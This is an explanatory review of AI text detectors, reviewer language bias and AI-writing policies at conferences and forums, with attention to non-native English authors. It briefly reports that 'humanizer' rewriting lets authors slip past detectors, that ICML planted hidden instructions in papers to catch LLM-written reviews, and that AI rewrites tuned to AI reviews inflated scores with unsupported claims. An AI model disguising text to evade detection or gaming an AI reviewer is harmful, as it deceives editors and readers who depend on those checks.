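Detectors can also misjudge a text that its author wrote and then polished with AI. A model did choose some of the words, but an editor would be wrong to take a flag as evidence that AI wrote the paper. This error is much more common than flagging unaided writing.

Karr and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, polish the prose of their abstracts from 2013–2015. Pangram had flagged none of the originals, but it flagged 64% of the rewritten versions, and GPTZero flagged 38%. For abstracts from 2023–2025, the figures were 80% and 49%. The detectors also flagged most abstracts that the model wrote from scratch using the article, so a flag alone could not show whether an author had used AI to polish her own abstract or to write the whole thing.

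The prompt called for at least some changes and more human-sounding prose, which goes beyond correcting grammar. Authors who ask only for corrections would probably face fewer flags. But Pratama found a similar pattern with a milder prompt for more clarity and readability, and Wang and colleagues found one with short scientific letters. *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (Du and Koga, 2025) reports that detectors in the Wang study judged 97% to 100% of the original letters to be human and flagged 75% to 85% after ChatGPT had polished them, though they flagged only 15% to 25% with high confidence.

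Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem. When Karr and colleagues raised Pangram's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6, it still flagged 80% of polished recent abstracts, down from 85%. Few texts score in the middle of the range, so moving the threshold there changes few results.

These results reverse the advice that authors might have drawn from the 2023 study, in which asking ChatGPT to enrich an essay's vocabulary made a false flag much less likely. Current detectors flag human text most often when AI has polished it. The studies used different texts and prompts, but vendors have also had years to train their products on AI-edited prose.

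Pratama also found this error more often in abstracts by non-native authors. He had ChatGPT and Gemini each polish the 72 original abstracts, producing 72 polished versions for native authors and 72 for non-native authors. GPTZero rated 25% of the non-native authors' versions (18 of 72) as entirely AI-written, compared with 11% of the native authors' versions (8 of 72). Its average AI score was also higher for non-native authors, at 45% compared with 31%.

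The difference is worrying, but the evidence for it is fragile. It rests on ten texts, and the statistical test (*p* = 0.036) treated two versions of the same abstract as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. ZeroGPT and DetectGPT showed no significant difference in average score. Like Wang and colleagues, Pratama used authors' institutions as a proxy for their language, which Du and Koga criticize as unreliable.

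If the gap is real, it may come from the editing instead of the detector. An AI model probably changes more words in an abstract with awkward English than in one that reads smoothly, which leaves more of the model's wording in the text. GPTZero could then apply the same standard to both groups and still label more non-native authors' work as AI-written. Pratama did not measure how much the models had changed each abstract, so his data cannot show whether this explains the gap.

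An unbiased detector would still flag more non-native authors, because more of them use AI. If it flagged half of all AI-assisted papers, it would flag 36% of papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers and 18.5% of papers from other countries, based on Holzwarth and colleagues' estimates for biomedicine.

Authors who want to deceive can mostly avoid detection. Karr and colleagues ran their AI-written and AI-polished abstracts through Undetectable AI, a "humanizer" that rewrites text to escape detection, and Pangram and GPTZero then missed at least 96% of them. The team did not check whether the humanizer had preserved the scientific meaning. An honest author who polishes her English with AI and doesn't use a humanizer is therefore more likely to be flagged than someone who generates a whole paper and disguises it.

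Hao concludes that no generally applicable method can reliably identify text that people and AI wrote together. Karr and colleagues recommend that institutions look at drafts, revision histories and the author's explanation of the work. Such evidence can clear an innocent author, but it takes time to collect, and more non-native authors would have to collect it.

### Ten thousand honest submissions

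Small differences in error rates can produce large differences in the number of people accused. Suppose a conference receives 10,000 papers written without AI, 4,000 by native English speakers and 6,000 by non-native speakers. Its detector wrongly flags 0.5% of the native speakers' papers and 2% of the non-native speakers'. These rates are invented, and the best detectors seem to do better on both. Suppose also that another 1,000 papers are AI-written in breach of the rules, with the same proportion of native to non-native speakers, and that the detector catches 80% of them.

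| | Native authors | Non-native authors |
|---|---|---|
| Honest submissions | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| False flags | 20 | 120 |
| AI-written submissions | 400 | 600 |
| Correct flags | 320 | 480 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 5.9% | 20% |

Non-native authors write 60% of the honest papers but receive 86% of the false flags. An overall false-positive rate of 1.4% would hide this difference because it averages the two groups. A flag is also wrong more often for non-native authors, about one time in five compared with one in 17 for native authors.

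A flag is more likely to be wrong when fewer submissions are AI-written. If only 100 of the submissions were AI-written, the detector would correctly flag 32 native and 48 non-native authors. It would still falsely flag 20 native and 120 non-native authors, so 38% of the flags on native authors and 71% of those on non-native authors would be wrong. An editor who treated every flag as proof would mostly punish honest non-native authors.

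The risk also grows over a career. If errors occurred at random, a native author who submitted 20 papers would have a 10% chance of at least one false flag, compared with 33% for a non-native author. But errors probably cluster, because a style that triggers a detector once is likely to trigger it again. Fewer authors would then face a false flag, but some would face one repeatedly.

AI polishing affects the number of flagged papers far more than these error rates do. Suppose that 30% of the honest native authors and 60% of the honest non-native authors had polished their papers with AI, as the conference allowed, and that the detector flagged 40% of polished papers from either group, which is close to GPTZero's rate on the older abstracts. It would flag 480 polished papers by native authors and 1,440 by non-native authors. Among the papers written without AI, it would flag 14 by native authors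 and 48 by non-native authors.

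## How reviewers read language as a sign of quality

Many journals and conferences hide authors' names so that nationality and reputation can't affect the verdict, but reviewers still see the prose. A reviewer who notices a missing plural *s* may guess that the author isn't a native English speaker, and may trust the research less as a result.

Lepp and Smith (2025), in *You Cannot Sound Like GPT*, describe how reviewers treat features of the prose as signs of where an author comes from, and then treat that supposed origin as a sign of how good the science is. Some reviewers put the guess in writing. One complained that a paper's authors were "either novices, not native English speakers" or had a supervisor who hadn't bothered to help.

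If reviewers objected only to language errors, a tool that corrected them would end the penalty. But if reviewers object to the kind of author they associate with those errors, any other clue to the author's origin can lead them to the same verdict. Reviewers can also have a good reason to mark a paper down for its English, since unclear sentences make research hard to check.

### Reviews at one conference, 2018–2024

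Lepp and Smith looked for this penalty in 76,453 reviews of 20,827 papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference that publishes reviews of both accepted and rejected papers. The papers were submitted from 2018, when the conference began hiding authors' names, to 2024. Language models trained on hand-labelled reviews classified each sentence as praise, criticism or neither, and identified the quality it concerned, such as novelty, accuracy or clarity. The average review contained 2.1 sentences criticizing a paper's clarity and 0.6 praising it.

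They estimated each author's origin from the earliest institution on the author's profile. This should be a better guide to first language than the current employer, because a researcher who studied in Beijing and now works in California counts as Chinese. They calculated the share of each paper's authors who came from Asia, from China, and from countries whose applicants Stanford University requires to take the TOEFL. The TOEFL group includes most of Europe, but also India and Nigeria, where English is an official language.

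The regressions adjusted for review length and for the reviewer's comments on other qualities. The table gives the association between the share of such authors and each outcome, in standard deviations of the outcome. An asterisk marks results that are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

| Outcome | Authors from | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | TOEFL countries | −0.042 | −0.026 |
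| | Asia | −0.038 | −0.015 |
| | China | −0.031 | −0.003* |
| Criticism of clarity | TOEFL countries | +0.022 | +0.011 |
| | Asia | +0.026 | +0.005* |
| | China | +0.021 | +0.007* |
| Praise of clarity | TOEFL countries | −0.018 | −0.008* |
| | Asia | −0.029 | −0.018 |
| | China | −0.031 | −0.027 |

Before ChatGPT, all three groups received lower ratings, more criticism of their writing and less praise for it. The penalties were small. If the coefficients are per standard deviation of the author share, as their size suggests, a paper whose authors all came from Asia scored about 0.18 points lower on a ten-point scale than one with no authors from Asia, and about 0.07 points lower after ChatGPT. Gaps of this size would rarely change a decision unless the paper was close to the acceptance threshold.

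All nine penalties shrank after ChatGPT's release, but Lepp and Smith regard the evidence as inconclusive because the error bars for the two periods mostly overlapped. They make an exception for China, because reviewers no longer rated its papers lower than others, though they still praised the writing less. Checking for overlap is stricter than testing the change directly. A direct test, using the standard errors implied by their results, shows a statistically significant improvement in three of the nine cases: the ratings of papers from China, the ratings of papers from Asia, and criticism of the clarity of papers from Asia.

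ChatGPT may not have caused the improvement. Lepp and Smith did not know which authors had used it, and their later period appears to include the 2023 conference, whose authors submitted about two months before ChatGPT's release. Including those papers would dilute any effect of ChatGPT, but some of the improvement may also have come before the release. Reviewers were also starting to use AI to write reviews, which could have changed how often they mentioned clarity.

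The data also cannot show how much of the original penalty was prejudice, because Lepp and Smith did not measure the writing itself and some of the criticism may have been fair. Adjusting for comments on novelty and accuracy helps isolate the effect of language on the rating, but it could hide bias if reviewers were harsher on those qualities when they suspected a foreign author.

### ChatGPT's style as a new sign

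To find out why the penalty had not disappeared, Lepp interviewed 14 conference participants, all of whom had reviewed papers. Thirteen had a first language other than English, and the other was an area chair, a senior researcher who oversees reviewers.

Interviewees saw wrong tenses, missing plurals and long, clumsy sentences as signs of a non-native author. Some linked these signs to the quality of the research. One reviewer wondered what else the authors had neglected if they hadn't even run the paper through Grammarly. A Chinese scholar said he graded papers more harshly when he believed their authors were in China, because elite universities require computer science students to have good English. He recognized such papers by certain phrases, which he avoided in his own writing. Another interviewee thought reviewers would attribute typos in a Princeton paper to haste, but the same typos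 in a paper from a non-English-speaking country to poor English.

After ChatGPT's release, grammatical errors became rarer, and interviewees noticed other clues. Words like "delve", flowery language and repetition suggested that an author had used ChatGPT. They also suggested a non-native author, because interviewees believed non-native authors used ChatGPT more and were less likely to notice its odd phrasing. One reviewer said a paper mostly in "GPT-style" left a negative impression. Another associated concise prose and fluent jargon with native speakers and experts. A third laughed at her own position ("It's damned if you do! Damned if you don't!"), because she had distrusted authors for their grammatical errors and now distrusted them for sounding like AI.

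Authors expected this reaction and tried to remove traces of ChatGPT from their papers. Some also lost human help. One said senior students and a supervisor used to rewrite sentences but now gave only general comments and left the grammar to the author and the software. Two interviewees felt that reviewers undervalued their research because it was not about English. *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (2026) examines this separate bias in reviews of language-technology papers.

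Lepp suggested in Stanford HAI's *How Language Bias Persists in Scientific Publishing Despite AI Tools* (2025) that time pressure encourages these shortcuts, because judging an author's style is quicker than judging the science. The interviews with 14 volunteers show that some reviewers reason this way, but they can't show how common this is or how much it changes scores.

### The same research in different English

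Experiments can isolate a reader's reaction to the English by keeping the research the same. In an early experiment, Politzer-Ahles and colleagues found that abstracts with identical scientific content received lower ratings in non-native-like English than in native-like English. According to Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) in *Style Over Substance?*, the test was limited to abstracts because the team had to alter the texts by hand. They also describe a 2014 study of the medical journal *Stroke*, which found lower acceptance rates for papers from non-English-speaking countries even after adjusting for other differences. That study is weaker evidence about language because it could not hold the research constant. Both studies predate ChatGPT.

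Readers are bad at telling whether AI has edited an abstract. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) used abstracts of machine-learning papers from before ChatGPT. A small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, edited each abstract and wrote another from the full paper. Of 69 readers with some expertise in the field, about half had to guess how each abstract was written, and the rest were told.

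Readers' guesses were no better than chance, with 35 of 98 correct. They thought AI had written or edited 18 of the 32 entirely human abstracts, but only 13 of the 33 entirely AI-written ones. One reader first attributed a human abstract to "a non-English speaker" and then decided that its structure might point to an LLM. This closely matches Lepp and Smith's interviews, except that the abstract was written without AI help.

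*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that reviewers did not penalize AI prose when they didn't know its source. The team paid 297 people with a background in computer science to edit either published abstracts or GPT-4o's versions of them for an imaginary conference. Three reviewers then compared each edited abstract with the published one and voted on whether to accept it. Acceptance did not depend on whether a person or GPT-4o had written the starting version.

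But 89% of the editors were native English speakers, and they earned a bonus if reviewers accepted their abstracts. The experiment therefore shows that fluent, motivated writers can make AI prose acceptable, but not that a scholar with weak English could do the same.

Real reviews suggest that the penalty for AI prose may depend on the quality of the paper. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) estimated the amount of AI text in papers and reviews at three machine-learning conferences, including ICLR. At ICLR in 2024 and 2025, reviewers who showed no sign of using AI gave an average score of 4.15 to papers estimated to contain more than 15% AI text, and 5.12 to other papers.

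To compare papers of similar quality, Sharma and colleagues grouped them by the score from one randomly chosen human review and analysed the remaining reviews. Among the weakest papers, those with AI text scored about one point lower, but there was no difference among the strongest. Reviewers may forgive AI prose when they admire the research, but one review is a noisy measure of quality, so the weak papers with AI text may have been worse than the others in their group. The strongest group also contained only 29 papers with AI text. Sharma and colleagues did not compare authors by country or language, so it is unknown whether reviewers treated non-native users of AI more harshly.

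### Telling readers about AI help

Readers may judge a text differently when they know AI helped with it than when they only suspect it. In Li, Liang and colleagues' *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024), people rated short articles with or without a note explaining how the writer had used ChatGPT. The note lowered ratings more when ChatGPT had drafted the article than when it had only edited it.

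Akpinar and colleagues found no such penalty among readers with machine-learning expertise. When told the source of each abstract, these readers chose the AI-edited version most often and rated all three versions higher than did readers who had to guess the source. Their greater familiarity with AI may explain the contrast. The type of text may also matter, since an abstract summarizes existing research, unlike an article that readers value partly for its originality.

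Neither experiment matches the situation of an author who declares AI help in a submitted paper. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, and they know of no study that has tested whether such a statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating.

### When the reviewer is an AI model

Reviewers increasingly use AI models to help write their reviews. Sharma and colleagues estimated that 27% of reviews at ICLR 2025 contained substantial AI-generated text. A model might be fairer to non-native English speakers than a hurried human reviewer, or it might have learned the same association between polished English and quality.

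Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested this on 504 papers from ICLR 2026, half accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, rewrote each paper in four ways. The native-like version had more varied vocabulary and sentence structure, and the non-native-like version had less varied vocabulary and structure. The confident version used more words such as "clearly" and fewer hedges such as "may", while the hesitant version did the reverse. All four versions had to keep the scientific content and remain grammatical.

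Six AI models then reviewed every version separately. Their average overall ratings, out of ten, were:

| Reviewing model | Native-like | Non-native-like | Confident | Hesitant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3 VL | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.7 |
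| GLM 4.7 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 5.3 |

Native-like wording made almost no difference to the six models. Five preferred it slightly more often than non-native-like wording and Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly less often, but none of these preferences was statistically significant. All six significantly preferred confident wording over hesitant wording, by ratios from 1.3 to 1 for Gemini up to 7 to 1 for Claude Sonnet. With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, Claude Sonnet would have accepted 21% of the papers only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the hesitant one.

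In a smaller test on 126 papers, the team compared a confident, non-native-like version of each paper with a hesitant, native-like one. Claude Sonnet scored the confident version higher for 24% of the papers and the hesitant version higher for 4%. The rest were ties. Confidence therefore mattered much more than sounding native.

All six models scored the hesitant versions lower than the original papers, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly higher. The hesitant versions were extreme, though, with 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words compared with 1.5 in the originals. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered their scores with all three models tested.

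This could affect scholars who use AI to edit their English. Liu and Zhu found that some tools cut hedges from students' essays while others added them. If the same happened with research papers, an author's choice of editing tool could change an AI reviewer's score, even if the reviewer had no preference for native English.

The result for native-like wording is only partly reassuring. The difference between the versions was large enough for a biased reviewer to notice, since GPT-5.5 preferred the native-like version 6.8 times as often as the other when the team instructed it to give substantial weight to linguistic style. But the non-native-like versions contained no grammatical errors and were fluent enough to publish. They resembled the work of a scholar who writes good English with a limited range of expressions. AI reviewers might treat an unedited draft with missing articles and confused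 tenses much more harshly.

AI editing can also raise an AI reviewer's score without improving the research. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had AI models rewrite 60 ICLR papers after seeing an AI review of each. Scores rose by 0.45 points on average on a ten-point scale, for about 25 cents a paper. Most of the changes were stylistic, though some rewrites added interpretations that the results did not support. Native English speakers can use AI editing too, so it would narrow the gap only if non-native speakers used it more or gained more from it.

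Disclosing AI help with language did not measurably lower ratings from the AI reviewers that Leysen and colleagues tested. They took 150 submissions to ICLR 2027, changed only the section on AI use, and had six models review the different versions. When the statement said that the authors had used AI only to check grammar and polish the writing, average ratings were between 0.07 points lower and 0.13 points higher than when it said they had used no AI, and neither difference was statistically significant.

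By contrast, every model marked papers down by 0.22 to 4.12 points on a ten-point scale when the statement said AI had done all the work. The statement therefore affected the scores, but the models did not mark papers down for polishing. Leysen and colleagues used only one wording for each kind of AI help and tested no OpenAI models, so other statements or reviewers might give different results.

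### Whether polishing removes the penalty

AI style reveals less about an author's first language than grammatical errors do, because many native speakers also use AI. Suppose half of a conference's papers come from non-native authors, and noticeable errors appear in 40% of their papers and 5% of native authors' papers. A reviewer who sees such errors and guesses that the author is non-native will be right 89% of the time (0.40 / 0.45).

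Once AI has removed the errors, a reviewer might look for AI style instead. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 72% of biomedical papers from mostly non-native countries use AI, compared with 37% of the rest. If both groups submitted equal numbers of papers, a reviewer who detected every use of AI and guessed that those papers came from non-native countries would be right only 66% of the time (0.72 / 1.09). Real reviewers would do worse, since Akpinar's readers could not recognize AI text at all. If native authors came to use AI as often as everyone else, the guess would be no better than chance.

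Even when language is a weaker clue to an author's origin, the penalty may not be smaller. A reviewer who distrusts AI-sounding prose, whoever wrote it, would still penalize more non-native authors, just as an unbiased detector would flag more of them. Such distrust may partly explain why, in Kusumegi and colleagues' data, AI-assisted papers with more complex abstracts were less likely to be published.

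The evidence suggests a partial improvement. At ICLR, the rating penalty shrank by between about 40% and 90%, depending on the group of countries, although ChatGPT may not explain all of the change. The evidence that AI style has replaced grammatical errors as a reason for distrust comes mainly from 14 interviews, and no experiment has measured how much this distrust harms authors. Any harm is probably greatest for scholars with weak English, who are least able to edit out the signs of AI.

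## Rules on AI writing at journals, conferences and forums

Many journals, conferences and online forums have written rules on AI writing that authors can read before submitting, whereas a reviewer who distrusts AI-sounding prose may never say so. Some venues let authors use AI to edit their English without disclosing it, and others require a statement. Some run an AI detector and label the text for readers, and a few reject text that scores above a threshold. The rules also differ in who judges whether a text complies and in what an honest author loses if that judgment is wrong.

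### What journals ask authors to declare

In 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors and the Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance many journals follow, said that an AI tool cannot be an author and that researchers must declare when they use one. Springer Nature, Elsevier and Wiley updated their instructions to authors. *Science* allows AI writing help if authors declare it.

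*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) classified the AI rules of 5,114 leading journals as of January 2025. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 1,529 had no identifiable rule, 27 banned AI writing, and two allowed it without mandatory disclosure. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure. Almost all the journals that required disclosure let authors use AI for writing and editing, and most asked for the declaration in the methods or acknowledgments section.

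At journals, authors usually decide for themselves whether to mention their use of AI, which is hard to judge when it helped only with language. According to Taubenheim, who advises journals on research integrity, most publishers permit light editing for grammar, conciseness and clarity as long as authors disclose it. But some publishers do not require authors to disclose "light editing". Glynn, a critic quoted by Bradford in *The Scientist*, wants them to end that exemption because light editing has no clear boundary. A native speaker who accepts three suggested commas is clearly exempt, but a non-native author who had AI smooth every sentence has to guess. Taubenheim suggests that such authors keep their first drafts and record all the help they had from AI.

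He and Bu also tested whether the rules changed behaviour. The AI fraction of abstracts rose at about the same rate in journals with and without a policy, and three other ways of detecting AI text gave the same result. This is only weak evidence that rules fail, because most of these rules permit AI editing and so give authors no reason to stop. Too few journals had a ban to measure its effect. He and Bu did not know when each journal adopted its policy, so some papers in the "policy" group may predate the policy, which would make the two groups look more alike.

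Disclosure is a better test of the rules, since most of them require it. He and Bu, of Peking University, found only 76 declarations of AI help in more than 75,000 papers. The rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in early 2025. Two-thirds of the 76 were in journals with an AI policy, but about 70% of all the journals had one, so there is little sign that a policy made authors more likely to declare.

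He and Bu put the ratio of AI use to disclosure at about 40 to 1 in early 2025. They divided the share of text that showed AI use (about 17%) by the share of papers that disclosed it (0.43%), so the ratio probably understates how many users kept silent. Using Holzwarth and colleagues' estimate that 77% of biomedical papers in 2025 showed signs of AI would raise the ratio to nearly 180 to 1. Many of those researchers may have used AI only for editing that some publishers exempt from disclosure, and He and Bu's method cannot distinguish polishing from drafting.

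Almost nobody enforces these rules, so they disadvantage the authors who obey them. He and Bu suggest that many authors do not disclose that they used AI because they fear closer scrutiny or bias from reviewers. Strict enforcement would most affect authors in non-English-speaking countries, who use the tools most.

### Disclosure at ICLR

ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires every paper for the 2027 conference to include a section on AI use, and the submission form also covers it. The organizers list common tasks and mark disclosure of each as required or recommended.

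Authors must disclose AI help with translation, but disclosure is only recommended when AI edits a paper for readability or drafts parts of it. A Korean scholar who writes her paper in Korean and has a model translate it must therefore say so, while an American who has the same model draft his introduction may leave it out. The organizers do not explain the difference. They may have meant translation of other material, such as interview transcripts or survey questions, but an author would reasonably assume that the rule covers her manuscript.

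If an AI tool introduces a substantial falsehood or plagiarized passage into a paper, the authors have violated the conference's code of ethics, and the organizers may reject the paper. Disclosing language help carries no formal penalty, and it did not measurably lower AI reviewers' ratings in Leysen and colleagues' test.

### Detectors as a first filter

In late 2025, after participants complained about AI-written papers and reviews, the company Pangram scanned all 19,490 submissions to the 2026 ICLR conference. It classified 9% as more than half AI text and 61% as mostly or entirely human-written, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). The company rated 21% of the reviews as fully AI-generated.

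ICLR's organizers announced that they would reject papers that extensively used LLMs without disclosing it. They would use detectors only to pick out papers for area chairs to check. Because detectors produce false positives, the organizers promised to act only if a chair found concrete evidence, such as invented references or false claims. A wrongly flagged author would therefore get an extra inspection instead of a rejection, though a chair who knows that a detector flagged the paper might read it less generously.

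The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rejected 497 papers in March 2026, about 2% of its submissions. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that these papers had authors who broke the conference's AI rules when reviewing other submissions. With few exceptions, each paper needed an author who would serve as a reviewer. The organizers had hidden instructions in the papers they sent out. If a reviewer had an LLM write the review from the paper, the hidden text prompted the model to include telltale wording.

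This method does not depend on how the reviewer writes, so plain or awkward English cannot trigger it. It requires the reviewer to give the model the paper itself, so a reviewer who only used the model to polish her own notes should be safe. ICML's *LLM Policy* assigned reviewers to different sets of rules, at least one of which explicitly allowed them to polish a finished review with an LLM.

Since May 2026, the preprint archive arXiv has banned scientists for a year if their papers contain invented references or other obviously AI-generated content, according to Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026). The archive's chairman holds authors fully responsible for whatever appears under their names. An author who used AI only for language could still be banned if the tool altered a reference unnoticed, as GPT-4o did when it deleted citations from a Ugandan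 paper. A year without arXiv would be a serious penalty in computer science and physics, where researchers often read preprints long before the published versions.

### Rejection by score at NeurIPS

The strictest use of a detector at a major AI conference in 2026 was in the NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting experiments. The track allowed AI in the research but limited it in the writing to "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes", and it required authors to state how they had used AI. The main conference had a different policy.

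NeurIPS (2026) describes how the track's chairs enforced the rule using Pangram's detector. The detector normally cuts a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words, estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text, and flags those with a probability above 0.75. A paper's score is the share of its windows that are flagged. A score of 100% therefore means that the detector flagged every window, though people may have written many of the sentences.

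With these settings, 28.2% of the 969 submissions scored 100%, compared with 8.2% a year earlier. To check the detector, the chairs ran it on papers from FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing whose papers often resemble position papers. None of 159 papers from 2022, before ChatGPT, scored 50% or more, and 1% of 204 papers from 2025 did.

A long window can turn one polished paragraph into 300 flagged words, so the chairs switched to windows of about 100 words. The share of submissions scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. They then set these thresholds for desk rejection, which means rejection without review:

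| Score | Further condition | Papers | Chance to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | 77 | No |
| 80% or more | An author had submitted several solo papers, at least one of them above this score, or had another desk rejection | 79 | No |
| 50% or more | The authors declared no AI use, or declared nothing | 22 | No |
| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Yes, until 15 June |

The rules put 301 papers, or 31% of submissions, up for rejection. Under the third row, an author who wrote without AI and truthfully said so would have her paper rejected at a score of 50%, with no ordinary appeal. But an author who declared AI polishing and scored 70% would face no action unless other evidence counted against the paper. Wrongful rejections of this kind should be very rare if the chairs are right that Pangram flags fewer than one in 1,000 unaided texts. At that rate, it would wrongly flag fewer than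 one paper on average, even if all 969 had been written without AI.

Authors who polished their English face a larger risk. The chairs took ten 100-word passages from the 2022 FAccT papers and had GPT-5.5 change them in a dozen ways, from proofreading to complete rewriting. Pangram flagged the forbidden edits and none of the permissible ones. Ten passages are too few to settle the matter, since a detector that flagged a fifth of all copy-edited passages would still flag none of the ten about 11% of the time. The passages also came from published papers, which probably needed less correction than a rough draft by someone with weak English. In Karr and colleagues' test, where the polishing went beyond copy-editing, Pangram flagged most of the polished abstracts.

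The 123 authors who could respond had to supply an online version history of the paper and identify the version before the AI editing, the one just after it and the final text. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked the result. The chairs said they might accept well-argued equivalents. A scholar who had written in a word processor without saving versions would struggle to produce this evidence. One who had drafted in Japanese would have a clear record of her own thinking, but the chairs might not be able to read it, and they classed translation as only borderline permissible.

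The chairs argue that AI prose can be polished and still depart from what the authors meant, leaving reviewers to find the differences. Careful use of AI often looks the same as careless use, and the chairs do not think the research community should have to tell them apart, so they put the burden of proof on authors. This is a reasonable way to protect volunteers from a flood of papers, but authors lose some of the time they save with AI editing to paperwork, and non-native authors use such editing most. The chairs published no breakdown of the rejected papers by country or language.

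### Labels on the EA Forum

Much of the discussion of AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend, takes place on online forums that don't require peer review. Two of the main ones are LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, which serves a movement concerned with doing the most good. Both changed their rules in 2026.

The EA Forum's first policy, published on 7 May, required authors to disclose AI writing at the top of a post (Tremlett and Francis, 2026, *EA Forum LLM-use policy*). People who had used AI only for research added needless warnings, while others posted low-effort AI text with a note claiming that they had edited it heavily. On 3 July the moderators dropped the requirement and began scanning every post with Pangram (EA Forum, 2026). Depending on its score, a post gets no label or is labelled partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written, while comments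 are not labelled.

The moderators set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI writing would not be labeled. An author can save a draft, wait a few seconds and see which label it would receive. If she disagrees, she can email the moderators or report her own post with an explanation. The preview makes a false positive much easier to deal with than at a conference, where authors learn the score after the deadline. It also lets someone who wants to hide AI text keep editing until the label disappears.

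The moderators encourage some AI help, such as a non-native speaker asking an LLM to point out grammatical problems and then correcting them. They also approve of letting the model redraft the whole post if the author adds a note saying so. Automatic labelling has made that note optional, but Pangram is likely to label a redrafted post.

A wrong label does not remove a post, but it can reduce its readership. One forum member wrote that he probably wouldn't read a post if an LLM had written half the words. Moderators also move low-quality posts off the front page, and they expect these to include almost all fully AI-written posts. They rejected a ban on AI writing because some writers find LLMs very helpful for expressing their ideas. They also rejected leaving everything to readers' votes because AI can make a post with only a few bullet points' worth of ideas look like a good one, which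 wastes readers' time.

A forum user called midtermist12 complains that suspicion of AI writing does harm. The user says that a post written with AI help met demands for rigour that similar posts escape, and that people with only an hour to spare or weak English may conclude that they should not post.

### Rejection and marked blocks on LessWrong

In its March 2025 rules, LessWrong told established users to add significant value to anything an AI produced, vouch for all of it and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. As a rough guide, they were to spend at least a minute per 50 words. First-time writers could not submit any AI text.

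The moderators later admitted that the clause on style had amounted to a ban, which they had enforced fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on established ones. Under the 2026 policy, LessWrong accepts text that a person wrote and an LLM "lightly edited". Text that an LLM wrote or substantially edited must go into a marked block that names the model. The site automatically rejects a post if AI text outside such a block pushes its score on the site's detector above a threshold. This now applies to established users as well as new ones, and the moderators said they would lower the threshold.

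The rule depends on what counts as light editing, and the policy defines "substantially" as "We'll know it when we see it." In the discussion below the announcement, a moderator drew the line somewhere between changing a few scattered sentences and rewriting several in a row. Authors who have used more help but stand behind every word can ask the moderators before publishing for permission to skip the block.

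Several established users asked for clarification. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, dictates his drafts, has Gemini tidy them in his own style and then edits the result. He worried that he would have to mark several popular posts as AI text. The moderators answered that they treated dictation differently, and that the four posts he had linked scored zero on their detector.

The moderators' main reason for the policy is that a post is a kind of testimony. Readers want to know what the author believes and how confidently, and they cannot learn this from a sentence an LLM wrote. The moderators also warn that AI editing often swaps words and adds qualifiers in ways that change the meaning without the writer noticing, a risk greatest for writers with weak English. Another reason is volume, with one moderator describing a daily deluge of new users who submit AI-written filler and claim to stand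 behind it. A commenter added that writing something yourself proves effort, and that using an LLM removes most of that proof.

*Are the LLM-writing rules here fair to non-native speakers?*, posted in 2025 under the earlier rules, describes the experience of a user with a TOEFL score above 90. The user wrote a comment about why people idealize foreign cultures, drawing on psychology and personal experience, then asked an LLM to check the grammar and phrasing. Moderators removed the comment as LLM-generated. The user now runs drafts through an LLM, deletes whatever sounds too smooth and sometimes puts non-native quirks back in.

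One reader called the removal a bug, and another, also a non-native speaker, found the comment perfectly normal. A professional editor replied that LLM-like prose put her off much more than slightly broken English and suggested asking only for typo fixes. Another reader doubted that people can ignore broken English so easily, because they tend to take it as a sign of weaker thinking.

The complaint suggests another reason, besides differences in the rules and the software, why Nanda's posts passed and this comment did not. Nanda asks the model to keep his voice and then edits until he is satisfied. The other user tends to trust the model's changes, assuming the original wording wasn't native enough, so more of the model's phrasing stays in the text even though the ideas are the user's own.

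This is one person's account, so it can't show how often such removals happen. LessWrong publicly lists rejected posts and the reasons for rejecting them, but not what language their authors speak. There appear to be no published rejection rates by language background for either forum or any of the conferences.

Since announcing the 2026 policy, the moderators have advised people who aren't fluent in English to write the post in their own language and ask an LLM for a direct, word-for-word translation, which the moderators say does not usually trigger the detector. This helps people who think best in Portuguese or Chinese. It is less helpful to people who draft in imperfect English, because they would first have to rewrite the draft in their own language.

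### The same draft at four venues

An author who moves between these venues has to relearn what counts as acceptable language help:

| AI help | ICLR 2027 | NeurIPS position papers 2026 | LessWrong 2026 | EA Forum since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting grammar | Disclosure recommended | Allowed, with a statement | Allowed | Encouraged |
| Rewriting several sentences in a row | Disclosure recommended | Borderline | Only in a marked block | Allowed, but may earn a label |
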